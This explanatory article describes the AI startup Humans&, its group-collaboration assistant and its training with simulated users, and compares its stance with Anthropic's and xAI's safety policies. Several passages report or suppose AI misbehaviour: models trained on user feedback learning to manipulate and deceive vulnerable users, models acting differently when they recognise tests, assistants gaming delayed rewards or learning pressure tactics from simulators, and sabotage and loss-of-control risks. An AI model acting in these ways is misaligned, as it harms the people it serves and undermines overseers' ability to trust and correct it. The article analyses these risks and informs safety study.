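# Humans&amp; on AI safety, compared with Anthropic and xAI

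## What is Humans&amp; and what does it mean by human-centric AI?

Humans& (pronounced "humans and") is an artificial intelligence company in California. Five people founded it in autumn 2025, including former researchers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. The company trains its own AI models and wants them to help people work with one another. It calls this human-centric AI, meaning AI that helps people pursue their own and shared goals, alone or in groups. The founders contrast this with the rest of the industry, where they see developers competing to build systems that finish long jobs without human involvement.

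"Human-centric" can describe a product, an opinion about jobs, or a way of preventing harm. A company that is human-centric in one of these senses may also be safer, but it doesn't have to be. When the founders of Humans& launched the company in January 2026, they spoke mostly about its product and about jobs.

### The founders and the money

Andi Peng came from Anthropic, where she worked on reinforcement learning and post-training for Claude. Post-training is the stage at which developers shape how a model behaves, after it has learned from a huge amount of text. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes her in its profile *Andi Peng* as leading national security safety evaluations at Anthropic while studying for a PhD at MIT. Such evaluations generally test whether a model could help someone do damage on a scale that worries governments.

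Eric Zelikman and Yuchen He both helped develop Grok at xAI. Georges Harik was Google's seventh employee and helped build its first advertising systems. Noah Goodman is a professor of psychology and computer science at Stanford. According to the venture capital firm Felicis, Harik and Zelikman had earlier written the paper *Quiet-STaR* with several of their co-founders. *Quiet-STaR* trained a language model to write short private notes while reading, and rewarded the notes that helped it predict the text that followed.

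On 20 January 2026 the company announced that it had raised $480 million at a valuation of $4.48 billion, as Reuters reported in *AI startup Humans&amp; raises $480 million at $4.5 billion valuation* (2026). This was a seed round, normally the first and smallest sum that a startup takes from investors. The company was about three months old and had about 20 staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly launched AI startup Humans&amp; raises $480M round backed by Nvidia, GV* (2026). It had no product on the market. The investment firm SV Angel and Harik, one of the company's founders, led the round. Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Google's venture arm GV also invested, and Pulse 2.0's *Humans&amp; Raises $480 Million Seed Funding At $4.48 Billion Valuation* lists others including Emerson Collective, Forerunner and DCVC.

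The total seems to have grown after the announcement. In March, the company's law firm, Goodwin (2026), put the round at more than $500 million with roughly the same valuation, which would fit a round that stayed open for a while. Reuters listed the founders' former employers as OpenAI, Alphabet and xAI, but OpenAI seems to be where early hires had worked, and the list should include Anthropic.

### What the company said it would build

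In its launch announcement, Humans&amp; used the phrase "connective tissue" for the role it wants AI to play, sitting between people and holding a group together. Accounts differ slightly on what the AI would connect. Pulse 2.0, working from the announcement, wrote of smoother collaboration between people and intelligent systems, while Scale Venture Partners' *Humans&amp;*, a profile by one of the investors, describes AI that strengthens how people interact with each other. The founders' own comparison is closer to the investor's version. They likened the product to an instant messaging service with an AI in the conversation, which could do research for a group of colleagues or friends without anyone leaving the chat. TWiST Ticker's *Finally, an AI that doesn't want your job!* gave another example, a chatbot that asks for more detail before it answers.

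The company said that to get there, it needed new work on long-horizon and multi-agent reinforcement learning, memory, and understanding users.

Suppose four people who run a food bank are planning a fundraising dinner in a group chat. Two want June, the third wrote three weeks ago that June was impossible, and the fourth has stopped replying. Someone then asks the AI assistant to write the invitation. An ordinary chatbot would probably write a decent invitation for June, because that was the request. An assistant of the kind Humans&amp; describes would remember the earlier message and ask whether June is still impossible for the third person. It might also check with the fourth before the invitation went out.

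Remembering the message is an example of memory, and guessing that this particular person's silence usually means "no" is an example of understanding users. "Multi-agent" refers to settings where several decision-makers affect one another. SiliconANGLE took it to mean AI models working with other AI models, which is one common use, but the term applies equally to a chat with four people and an assistant.

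In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and an automatic process adjusts it towards the ones that score well. As SiliconANGLE noted, this spares developers the cost of labelling their training data by hand, but it can require many expensive chips, which may be one reason Humans& raised so much. In the simplest version, each attempt ends when the model gives its answer, and only that answer is scored. The June invitation would score well under this method. Felicis, an investor with an interest in promoting the company, centred its case on this problem, arguing that existing training teaches models to chase the most immediate "right" outcome, while a group's success depends on consequences that arrive much later.

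So the score should come later too, based on whether the dinner happened and whether all four organisers turned up. But by then the assistant may have sent two hundred messages, and one score at the end gives very little information about which of them helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it gets worse as tasks get longer. Scoring this way is also slow, because a real dinner takes months to arrange and reinforcement learning usually needs thousands of attempts.

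Developers can avoid the delay with a user model, a model trained to behave like a person and then used as a practice partner or test subject for an assistant. (Despite the similar name, this is different from the assistant's own understanding of its users.) With four simulated organisers, a developer could run the food bank's chat thousands of times in an afternoon. But the assistant learns whatever works on the simulated people. If the simulated treasurer always gives in after one polite message, the assistant will learn that one polite message is enough. Humans&amp; later used its own user model, Persimmon, to train Ampersand, the assistant model it released in October 2026.

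Groups also complicate alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. This is already hard with one user. When four users disagree, they have no single shared aim, so the developer has to decide whether the assistant should side with the majority, the person who typed the request, or the person who would lose most. This choice will come up all the time in Humans&amp;'s product. Scale Venture Partners lists negotiating tradeoffs among the skills that Humans&amp; wants to train, alongside clarifying what users want and proposing plans.

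Autonomy is an AI system's ability to work for long stretches without a person stepping in. With the food bank's email account and bank card, the assistant could book the hall and pay the caterer by itself. How much the four organisers matter then depends on their participation and their oversight, which people often confuse. Participation means taking part in the work, for example by arguing about the menu. Oversight means being able to inspect what the assistant does, correct it or stop it. A treasurer who never opens the chat but can cancel any payment has oversight without participation. The organisers could also have participation without oversight, if the assistant chatted with all four of them but spent the money in a way that nobody could undo.

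The founders described the same plans more broadly in interviews. In January 2026, they told TechCrunch that coordination was the next aim for AI. The idea's appeal is clear in the food bank example, where current chatbots can already write the invitation but the hard part is getting four people to agree on a date. Zelikman had earlier described the idea in terms of intelligence and emotional intelligence in *Humans&amp;*, an interview with Sarah Guo for the No Priors podcast. According to the show notes, the industry's obsession with smarter models may be producing the wrong kind of intelligence. The notes also present long-term memory partly as a convenience, since people would no longer have to explain their background every time.

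These claims about where AI would be most useful are also a commercial bet. A twenty-person company is unlikely to beat Anthropic or Google at building a generally smarter model, so it makes sense to look for a skill the larger companies have neglected.

### Peng's objection to autonomy

When Humans& launched, Peng told the New York Times that she disliked how Anthropic was training its models to work alone for hours. She thought the industry's enthusiasm for such systems showed that it wanted machines to take over people's jobs, whereas she saw people and machines as "complementary".

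Although Peng was a safety researcher at Anthropic, her objection when she left was about jobs, with some personal motivation mixed in, since she also has a view of what machines are for. The Times article, which appears in Telecomlive's *An AI startup says it wants to empower workers, not replace them*, opens by recalling that she belonged to a team that tried to keep Anthropic's technology from telling lies or harming its users' mental health. It then describes what it presents as a much larger problem, that Anthropic and many others were trying to build technology that would systematically replace people at work. "Larger" is the reporter's word, and Peng might rank the two differently. She did not argue that a model working alone is more likely to deceive people or escape their control, though she was well placed to do so because she had run safety evaluations at Anthropic.

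Peng's complaint is in some tension with the company's own research list. SiliconANGLE explained "long-horizon" tasks as complex ones that take a model hours or more, which is very close to what she objected to. Scale Venture Partners, an investor, uses the term differently. It says Humans&amp; is training models to pursue long-horizon goals through collaboration, so people stay involved even when the work is long.

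That is a real difference in the product, but it is less clear that the underlying model is of a different kind. A model that can pursue a goal through six weeks of group chat can presumably also pursue it without the group. Felicis looks forward to AI that is "able to plan and set goals like we do", but many people who work on AI safety would want to watch that ability closely.

### A product, a view about jobs, or a safety claim

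The product goal appears nearly everywhere in the launch material. Humans&amp; wants to build AI that helps groups communicate and get things done, and it thinks this requires a new way of training. Scale Venture Partners' *Announcing our investment in humans&amp;* rests on the same idea, that progress comes when people understand and trust one another. The claim can be tested by checking whether teams work better with the product.

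On jobs, Humans&amp; holds that AI should strengthen what workers contribute and not replace them. The founders express this view most clearly when they talk to the press. Bowden (2026), in *New AI Startup Humans&amp; Raises $480M Seed at $4.8B Valuation*, described it as the company's goal, and TWiST Ticker reported that worry about AI replacing workers brought the founders together.

This position is softer than it first sounds. SiliconANGLE, citing the Times, reports that the company's models should also automate "other tasks that suit machines", and a lot depends on who decides which tasks those are. Even an assistant meant to empower people could put some out of work. If it lets five people do the work of eight, the other three may be looking for jobs. Harik told the Times that it is mostly teams "who build amazing things", which is probably true, but those teams could still be smaller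 than they are now.

A separate claim, about safety, would be that AI of this kind is less likely to cause serious harm than AI that works alone. No statement from the launch has turned up in which Humans& says this. The closest statements are fairly weak. Harik told the Times that many of the company's investors "are human, and they care where humanity is going", but that is an expression of goodwill. Felicis, an investor, promised a "reliable" long-term partner, but that concerns whether the product works for its users. Peng's background gave the company real safety expertise from the start, but it doesn't show what the company planned to do with that expertise.

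Some readers still thought the founders were promising safety. In *Grinning Wolf Tells Little Red Riding Hood That Her Safety Is His Top Priority*, an article on the technology site Futurism, Landymore mocked them for it, although the plan he described was to build collaboration software and empower people instead of replacing their jobs.

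## How does its approach differ from those of Anthropic and xAI?

Anthropic and xAI both make a kind of safety claim that Humans& did not make at its launch. Anthropic, founded in 2021, holds that very capable AI could cause a catastrophe and that a careful developer can measure and limit the danger. Elon Musk, who founded xAI in 2023, has argued that an AI built to seek the truth would have its own reasons to keep humanity around. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, but the safety framework from that June (the company's published rules on testing for dangerous capabilities and responding to them) still carries xAI's name.

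The comparison is a bit unfair to Humans&, which is much younger and smaller. Anthropic was about two years old when it published the first safety framework listed by Anthropic (2026), in September 2023, and xAI took about as long to finish one. Anthropic's models can also do things that a planning assistant for groups presumably can't, so some of Anthropic's precautions would be pointless at Humans&.

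### The harms they name

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic organised it around four abilities a model might acquire. The first is helping someone with an ordinary science degree make a known chemical or biological weapon, and the second is standing in for one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new one. The third is sabotaging an institution that relies heavily on the model. Anthropic thinks this danger is nearest at AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successor. The fourth is speeding up research, above all AI research, so much that the other dangers arrive very quickly.

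xAI (2026), in the June edition of its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, also names four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That overlaps a lot with Anthropic's list, but xAI is more doubtful about loss of control and calls the exact scenarios "speculative". In the December 2025 edition, xAI (2025) had written that better hacking skills raise "the risk of a rogue AI". By June the company had changed that sentence to warn of "adversarial parties" using the model in a cyberattack. It's one sentence in a long document, and loss of control is still on the list, but the edit moves the danger from the model to the people who misuse it.

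Neither Anthropic's nor xAI's list of harms includes job losses, the harm that the founders of Humans& talked about most. So the three companies mostly aren't offering rival ways to prevent the same harm.

### Claude's constitution and Musk's curious AI

Anthropic trains Claude with a document it calls a constitution, which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give the highest priority to being "broadly safe". Anthropic uses the phrase narrowly, to mean that Claude should not undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct AI during the current period of AI development. Claude may disagree and may refuse to help with something it considers wrong, but it should not lie to the people overseeing it, sabotage their work or try to escape monitoring.

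Anthropic wants its models to accept correction even when they disagree, because training is imprecise. A developer might accidentally give a model bad values, and the model might not notice. If it accepts correction anyway, people can find and fix the mistake. Accepting correction only when it agreed would be much less useful, because a model with bad values can be as confident as one with good values.

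Musk's argument relies on the model's own motives. He said on Fox News in April 2023 that an AI that cares about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it. xAI still describes its mission as understanding the universe through "maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI".

The argument is weakest where it assumes that an AI that finds humans interesting would keep them safe. Scientists find mice interesting and keep many of them alive, but they also harm them in experiments. A curious AI could want humans to exist without wanting them to decide anything, and it might learn more by experimenting on them than by leaving them alone. The truth-seeking half of the idea is more useful, since people can supervise a model more easily if it reports honestly what it has done, although a model could still do something terrible and report it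 honestly.

In practice, xAI doesn't rely on the argument much. The safeguards in its framework are fairly ordinary. xAI trains models to refuse harmful requests, gives them standing instructions and filters questions about weapons. For loss of control, the framework lists oversight methods meant to scale with the model, training against deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and tests of agents in sealed environments.

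Grok's behaviour in early 2026 raised doubts about the truth-seeking idea. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews media for families, found that Grok often generated sexual and violent material and was poor at identifying users under 18. Grok and xAI were also under investigation over the spread of explicit AI-generated images of women and children. Common Sense Media rated the overall risk "Unacceptable" after assessing the mobile app, the website and the Grok account on X.

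The bad images expose a gap in Musk's approach, though they don't refute his argument, which was about extinction. The goal of understanding the universe doesn't particularly lead a model to refuse requests for fake sexual images. Preventing those images takes ordinary refusals, filters and age checks, and based on Common Sense Media's evidence, xAI had done too little of this work.

### What they publish

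xAI started late. Developers usually describe a new model's training, tests, limits and risks in a system card, also called a model card. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without one, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported for Fortune. In August it published its first model card and a framework in which xAI (2025) discussed numerical thresholds that it "may utilize". *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the framework would reduce risk very little. In the discussion below the post, one comment dismissed a model's tendency to lie under pressure as almost unrelated to misalignment. That seems too strong, since a model that lies to its overseers is harder to correct, but honesty in a test is certainly a long way from safety.

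xAI's reporting has since become more regular. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, covers malicious use and loss of control, along with the model's abilities in weapons science, hacking and manipulation.

Anthropic publishes far more. It releases system cards for its models and has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, covering every publicly deployed model and some that it uses only internally. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) supports the conclusion that its models won't commit sabotage with eight separate claims, so critics can challenge each one individually. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

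Anthropic's newest system card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), the two share the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

For the biology section of the card, Anthropic had people work with the model on hard research problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 people who worked on that problem, 13 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of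 small changes to existing work.

Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, and tentatively accepted that the risk from misalignment was "low", but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have met the threshold. The complaint is fair, because without a number fixed in advance, each new model can be treated as a modest improvement on the last, and none ever has to be declared over the threshold.

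Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to check whether it had recognised a test and let that affect a real choice. The card reports that this happened in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour tests, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objected that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, including whether it made it better or worse. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, its good results would be partly due to being tested.

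### The threshold Anthropic met in November

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. The baseline for that doubling is the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to the research, measured over at least three generations of models.

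Double speed means two years of progress in one, and each year's gains multiply those of the year before. If a normal year tripled both computing power and efficiency, training would be 3 × 3 = 9 times larger in effect. A double-speed year would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times larger.

The policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed, and this clause mattered in the autumn of 2026. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling attributable to AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then examined the company's internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but that the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated the acceleration at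 about 1.9 times, and potentially up to 3.

Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reading the published evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on its investigation.

On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the new system card that it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. Mowshowitz, however, thought the model should have triggered the threshold.

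Anthropic's position fits the wording of its policy, but the word "expect" is there so that the company can act early. In this case, outside reviewers saw the warning signs before Anthropic declared the threshold met. Readers can't check much of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

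### When they would hold a model back

Meeting the threshold doesn't automatically oblige Anthropic to stop. Before it rewrote the policy in February 2026, Anthropic had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones carry on, the careless ones will determine the pace of development. So it promises to delay in narrower circumstances, for example when it has a model past the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Otherwise it "would strongly consider pausing". Anthropic does have one firm duty once a model passes the threshold, which is to get outside review of any risk report that covers the model and leaves out important information.

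On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". The pause is better evidence of that willingness than any policy document. But a company that pauses general release can still use newer models itself, and the research threshold is mostly about what happens inside the company.

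xAI promises to release a model only if it finds the risks "acceptable". It may also keep some features for trusted partners, and it may temporarily shut a system down if leaving it on would make harm materially more likely. The release rule comes with no figure, so a lot depends on xAI's judgement. At Anthropic the decision also rests with insiders, usually the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. If they justify going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that competitors already pose, they need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company.

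Humans& does not appear to have published a comparable rule for delaying or restricting a model.

### Taking part and staying in charge

Anthropic's engineering shows that people can oversee work they take little part in. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, describes agents that run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. As people take part in a shrinking share of the work, Anthropic plans to stay in charge by logging all its critical AI development and having AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff and models. An engineer who wrote none of the code could still stop the job, but this kind of oversight works only if someone reviews what the monitors flag.

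Participation without oversight could be a particular problem for Humans&, because an assistant that mediates between people also controls much of what they learn about each other. For example, an assistant might settle next year's budget with five department heads by talking to each of them every day. Each could feel very involved without being able to see what it tells the other four.

Humans&'s launch statements are nearly all about participation. Anthropic talks mostly about oversight, and it is deliberately giving up human participation in its own research. xAI also focuses on oversight, since it defines loss of control by whether people can direct, modify or shut down a model, but it gives less detail than Anthropic.

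A company can aim to build AI that serves people and also insist on containing it. In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, set out a plan for "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. This sounds a lot like Humans&'s approach, but Suleyman also argued that developers must be able to contain such systems, and he preferred specialised AI with limited autonomy. For Humans&, the equivalent safeguards might be a record of what the assistant told each member of a group and a way to undo what it did. The company's plans don't exclude either, but whether participation makes AI safer without them remains an open question.

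### Would the new state laws apply to Humans&?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of this publishing mandatory. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a basic transparency report with each new model of that size and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies, must also publish a safety framework.

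Humans& almost certainly falls below the revenue threshold. It had nothing to sell when it launched, and investment doesn't count as revenue. Its investors wouldn't normally count as affiliates unless they controlled it.

The computing test is harder to apply, especially to a company that adapts another developer's model. California's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that a developer applies to an earlier model. If another company used 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and Humans& used 2 × 10²⁵ to adapt it, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶. That is just over the threshold, although Humans& would have done less than a fifth of the computing. On a narrower reading, only the 2 × 10²⁵ used by Humans& would count, and the law wouldn't apply.

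New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main duties, which include publishing a safety framework and reporting critical incidents within 72 hours, also apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so they probably wouldn't apply to Humans& either. Whether California's law covers Humans& at all depends on how much computing went into Ampersand and any model underneath it, and is unclear without those figures.

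## Does keeping people at the centre make an AI system safer?

Humans& does not appear to have published an argument that human-centric AI is safer. The argument below is a reconstruction of the best case, based on what the company and its staff have said on other subjects.

1. People who take part in a task notice mistakes that nobody would notice if the AI worked alone.
2. A model that understands people is better at working out what they want, so it serves their aims better.
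3. AI that complements people leaves them with skills, jobs and bargaining power, which they can use to change course if something goes wrong.

If all this is true, AI built around people should cause less serious harm than equally capable AI that works alone. The systems compared must be equally capable because a weak assistant is safer than a strong one for reasons unrelated to its design.

Taylor Sorensen, who joined the company in November 2025, has come closest to making this argument. In the blog post *On joining humans&amp;* (2026), Sorensen wrote that people sometimes start a project without knowing what they want, that developers should train AI to help people live good lives, and that AI should add to human agency whenever possible. These are personal views, and Sorensen warned that colleagues might not share them. Sorensen also described preventing the worst harms from AI as valuable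 work that other people are doing, which suggests that safety wasn't the main reason for joining.

### Noticing mistakes

People are often bad at catching an AI's mistakes, even when they are taking part in the work and it is in their own field. Dratsch and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, many deferred to it, and the least experienced group got about 20% right and the most experienced about 45%.

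*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

A defender of Humans& could reply that reading a scan is the wrong comparison. When a food bank organiser tells the assistant that June is impossible, the organiser is correcting it about their own life, and they are a far better source on that than any model. This seems right to me, but it narrows the premise to subjects on which people are a better source than the model.

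Involving people should work best at reducing a model's errors about what they want. It should help much less when the model's knowledge exceeds theirs or its output conceals what it has done, the cases that worry safety researchers most.

A group might still do better than one person. Suppose each of four organisers has a 30% chance of spotting a given mistake. If they check independently, the chance that all four miss it is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so the group catches about 76% of mistakes. But if all four trust the assistant for the same reason, they will tend to miss the same mistakes, and the group may do little better than one member.

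Design can help too. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people followed wrong AI suggestions less often when the software made them think first, for instance by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced their reliance most, which is a problem for any company that needs users to enjoy its product.

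### Understanding people and manipulating them

A model that understands people can use that understanding to help them or to take advantage of them. For example, an assistant that can tell when a treasurer's silence means "no" can probably also tell when the treasurer is too tired to argue.

Whether keeping people at the centre makes an AI system safer depends heavily on what training rewards. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to get positive feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive those users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, models learned to identify them and treat them differently, while behaving well with nearly everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Because the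 users were simulated, the experiment is better evidence about what such training encourages than about how often the manipulation would work on real people.

AI can persuade real people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This power may come more from training than from a detailed picture of each user. An earlier study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), found that training a model to persuade made much more difference than tailoring its messages to the individual. This is mildly reassuring for Humans&, since it makes the reward a bigger worry than the memory.

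Sorensen proposes choosing a better reward. *On joining humans&* cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a good measure stops being good once people aim for it. Social media companies aimed for engagement and got polarisation and anxiety, and chatbots trained on users' preferences can become sycophantic. Sorensen would instead ask whether the AI helped people achieve their stated goals, whether they still felt good about it days later, and whether it helped them connect with others.

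Those are better targets, but a model can game them too. If the assistant's score depends on whether the organisers achieve their goal, it could talk them into an easier goal, such as a smaller dinner. A developer could prevent this by recording everyone's goals at the start and scoring against those. But then the assistant would get no credit for helping people change their minds for good reasons, which is much of what Sorensen wants it to do. A delayed score doesn't by itself distinguish good persuasion from bad, so somebody has to make that judgement.

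So a model that understands people serves them better only if its training has also given it the right aims. Getting those aims right is the alignment problem that the argument was supposed to help with.

### Practising on simulated people

Ampersand was trained with people simulated by Persimmon, so it may have learned habits that work only on simulated people. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* (Lin and Tomlin, 2025) described this weakness of reinforcement learning before the company existed. If a strange message can force the user model to cooperate, a model trained for long enough will learn to send it, even though a real person would ignore it.

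Lin and Tomlin were writing about ordinary language models told to play a user. Such a model plays a student poorly, because it understands any explanation immediately and may go on to prove a graduate-level theorem. It also plays a patient poorly, because it volunteers every symptom. When told to shop for an espresso machine, it accepts the first reasonable suggestion, because it will never have to clean the machine. An assistant that practises on these users doesn't need to learn to explain clearly, ask good questions or find out what someone cares about.

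Simulated users have perfect memory and can absorb a huge report at once. The assistant therefore isn't rewarded for breaking its work into pieces that a person could check for errors.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how badly this can go. Suppose an assistant wants people to agree to a plan and can either pressure them or explain it clearly. The table gives the share who agree.

| | Pressure | Clear explanation |
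|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 80% | 60% |
| Real people | 40% | 60% |

During training, the assistant tries both methods on simulated people. Pressure succeeds more often with them, so each adjustment makes the assistant use it more. If *p* is the share of conversations in which it uses pressure, its success rate is 0.6 + 0.2*p* with simulated people and 0.6 − 0.2*p* with real ones. As *p* rises from 0 to 1, the training score on the developer's charts climbs from 60% to 80%, while success with real people falls from 60% to 40%.

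Adding some real people to the training might not be enough. If a share *r* of the conversations were with real people, pressure would succeed 0.8 − 0.4*r* of the time overall. The assistant would learn to explain only if that rate fell below 60%, so more than half the conversations would have to be with real people. Improving the user model looks easier. It doesn't have to be exactly right, because any version on which pressure succeeds less than 60% of the time would teach the assistant to explain.

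Some evidence suggests that better user models help. PulseAugur's *New research tackles AI agent training with realistic user personas* describes an experiment in which researchers trained assistants with different user simulators and tested them with real people. Assistants did significantly better when their simulators were grounded in real human behaviour than when a language model simply played a role. Another team made agents more robust by giving simulated users more realistic and varied personalities.

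A realistic user model can't solve the manipulation problem, though. If real people also gave in to pressure 80% of the time, the user model would be accurate and training would still teach the assistant to use pressure. To avoid that, the developer has to score how the assistant got people to agree as well as whether they did.

### When members of a group disagree

Suppose the four food bank organisers rate two possible dates from 0 to 10. June gets 10, 9, 0 and 4, and July gets 5, 5, 6 and 5. June has the higher total, 23 to 21, but the third organiser can't come in June, while July suits everyone moderately well. An assistant that maximises the total will choose June, and one that protects whoever would lose most will choose July. Understanding the organisers better wouldn't decide between the dates, because the ratings already show exactly what each of them wants.

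The organisers may also learn to misreport their ratings to get the result they want. If the third one claims to rate July at 9 instead of 6, July wins by 24 to 23. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that with three or more possible outcomes, any voting rule without an element of chance either gives one voter all the power or sometimes rewards people for misstating their preferences. A perceptive assistant might spot the exaggeration and discount it, but then it would be trusting its own guess about how much someone cares over what that person said.

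Sorensen hopes that AI can act as an "uninterested third party" that guides discussions and helps people reach consensus. Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested something similar in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They trained a model to write statements that people with different political views could support, and participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Participants could read and criticise the proposed statements. An assistant that talks to each person privately would be much harder to check, and it could favour one side just by choosing which compromise to mention first.

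Neutrality is even harder at work, where the employer usually pays for the software. If a manager asks the assistant to help persuade a team to work weekends, its earlier chats may show who needs the money and who hates confrontation. Before selling to employers, a developer would need to decide whether the assistant may use this information to persuade people, and tell the team what the rule is.

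### Misusing imitations of people

A good user model is also a good tool for pretending to be a person. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) reports a study in which judges talked to a person and an AI and tried to tell them apart. They picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, as the human 73% of the time when it had a carefully written personality. Models did better when told to act like ordinary people instead of polished assistants. Developers want user models to do the same, and fraudsters would also want a model that can do this.

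Imitating a particular person also creates opportunities for misuse. Stanford researchers built agents that imitate 1,052 real people, based on interviews with them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI agents simulate 1052 individuals personalities with impressive accuracy*, these agents predicted people's survey answers better than agents given only demographic facts or a short self-description. Park, one of the researchers, called for social standards and protections against misuse. A scammer with a copy of a victim could test a thousand approaches on it in private and send the victim only the one that worked best.

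Well-meaning organisations could misuse the technology too. A company might ask simulated employees about a new policy instead of real ones because the simulated ones answer faster. In *Towards a science of human simulation*, Althoff calls simulating individuals "a double-edged sword" that could give underrepresented people more of a voice but could also exclude or misrepresent them. Althoff argues that current models tend to serve a fictitious average user. People who differ from that average would lose most if an organisation consulted simulations instead of them.

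None of this is unique to Humans&, and general-purpose models can already do a lot of it. But a developer that specialises in imitating people has more reason than most to limit who can use its user model and which people that model can imitate.

### Skills, jobs and power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI rebelling. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, buy things and fight. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve those interests. People with less economic power also find it harder to win political protection, so losses in one area lead to losses in another, and people may eventually be unable to reverse them.

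If this is right, keeping people useful is a way to prevent a catastrophe. That would connect the founders' worry about jobs to the largest risks from AI, which Peng didn't do when Humans& launched. This is probably the most promising part of the case for human-centric AI as a safety approach.

But an employer can include people in the work without needing them. Suppose a team of eight costs $800,000 a year. With a collaborative assistant, five people could do the same work for $500,000, plus $50,000 for the software. An autonomous system could do it for $200,000. An employer that kept the five would pay $350,000 more each year than a competitor that used the autonomous system. It could afford this if the five did noticeably better work, but Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that this advantage may shrink as AI improves, since adding people tended to make results worse when the AI alone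 was already better than people alone. If the advantage disappeared, the five would keep their jobs only as long as their employer was willing to pay extra.

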